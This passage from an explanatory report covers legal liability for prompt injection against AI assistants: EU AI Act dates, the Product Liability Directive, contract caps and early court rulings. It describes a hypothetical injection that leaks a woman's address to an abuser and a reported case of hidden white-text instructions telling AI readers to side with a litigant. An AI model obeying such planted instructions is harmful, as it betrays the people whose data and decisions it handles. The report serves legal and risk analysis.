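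Among other rules, the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to resist attempts by outsiders to manipulate them. The rules for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Systems in listed uses that are on the market before the 2027 date are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) adds a date of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

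An assistant that answers questions about repairs probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but one that helps an EU public authority decide who qualifies for social housing might be.

The United States has no general national law on data breaches, but every state requires organisations to notify people about certain kinds of breach. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which might include falsely advertising that a product "stops" prompt injection. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a bipartisan Senate proposal, which isn't law, to impose civil and criminal liability on the makers and users of advanced AI models for misuse of those models.

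### Who pays

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software and AI, regardless of fault. The law firm Reed Smith says that a failure to meet security requirements or supply security updates can count as a defect. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, people can claim for psychological harm as well as damage to property.

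The directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, though Jones Day (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. Each member state must pass its own law, and some are late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill to parliament.

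Suppose a woman and her landlord are in an EU country that has passed the law, and her violent former partner gets her address through an injection and attacks her. She could claim against the vendor for her injuries, and the vendor's liability wouldn't be reduced just because someone else attacked her. But she would have to show that the assistant was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. The vendor could argue that no LLM application is immune to injection. She could reply that the vendor could have built a lookup tool limited to the sender's own record, which would have protected her. Her argument seems stronger because it doesn't require a perfect model, but no court has had to decide it.

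Her neighbour, who lost only money when a thief used his leaked bank details, would have no claim under the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the directive excludes financial losses of this kind. It also reports that a company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer, so it can't avoid liability by saying that another company made the model. A landlord in the EU that built its own assistant could be a manufacturer too.

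The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI in cases where the claimant must prove fault. In October 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discussed the gaps this left and the renewed calls for legislation, and *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of the European Parliament were split over bringing the rules back.

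The contract between the vendor and the deployer usually determines who pays for a loss. Software vendors commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees and exclude indirect losses. If the association paid £12,000 a year under such a contract, it could recover at most 3% of a £400,000 loss from a leak. The Product Liability Directive wouldn't change this even for an EU landlord. It stops a manufacturer from using a contract to escape an injured person's claim, but it doesn't cover a landlord's business losses. Before signing, the association could ask for a higher limit for data breaches and a promise to report any breach within 24 hours, which would leave it time to meet its own reporting deadline.

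Bank customers face a similar problem. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details would bear the losses. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jamie Dimon warns AI agents accessing bank accounts shift liability to customers* (2026) reports the warning less strongly, saying that responsibility for misuse "could shift". In June, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) called the broader question of who is liable to consumers "wide open".

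### The few rulings so far

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator seems to have publicly ruled against or fined a deployer or vendor over a prompt injection, though a minor case could have gone unnoticed and a settlement could have been kept private. A US court has, however, punished an attacker. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) describes a man suing the New York Bariatric Group who hid instructions in a court filing, in tiny white text, telling any AI system that read it to side with him. The judge called it "serious litigation abuse" and revoked his right to file electronically, reportedly the first sanction of its kind in the United States.

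A German ruling from June 2026 may matter more to deployers, although it didn't involve injection. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court held Google liable for the AI-written summaries in its search results. It rejected Google's defence that users could check the answers themselves and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. Other courts may disagree, and a letter about a repair differs from a search result. Even so, if the association's assistant sent a tenant false information, the association shouldn't count on an email footer saying that AI wrote the message and may make mistakes.
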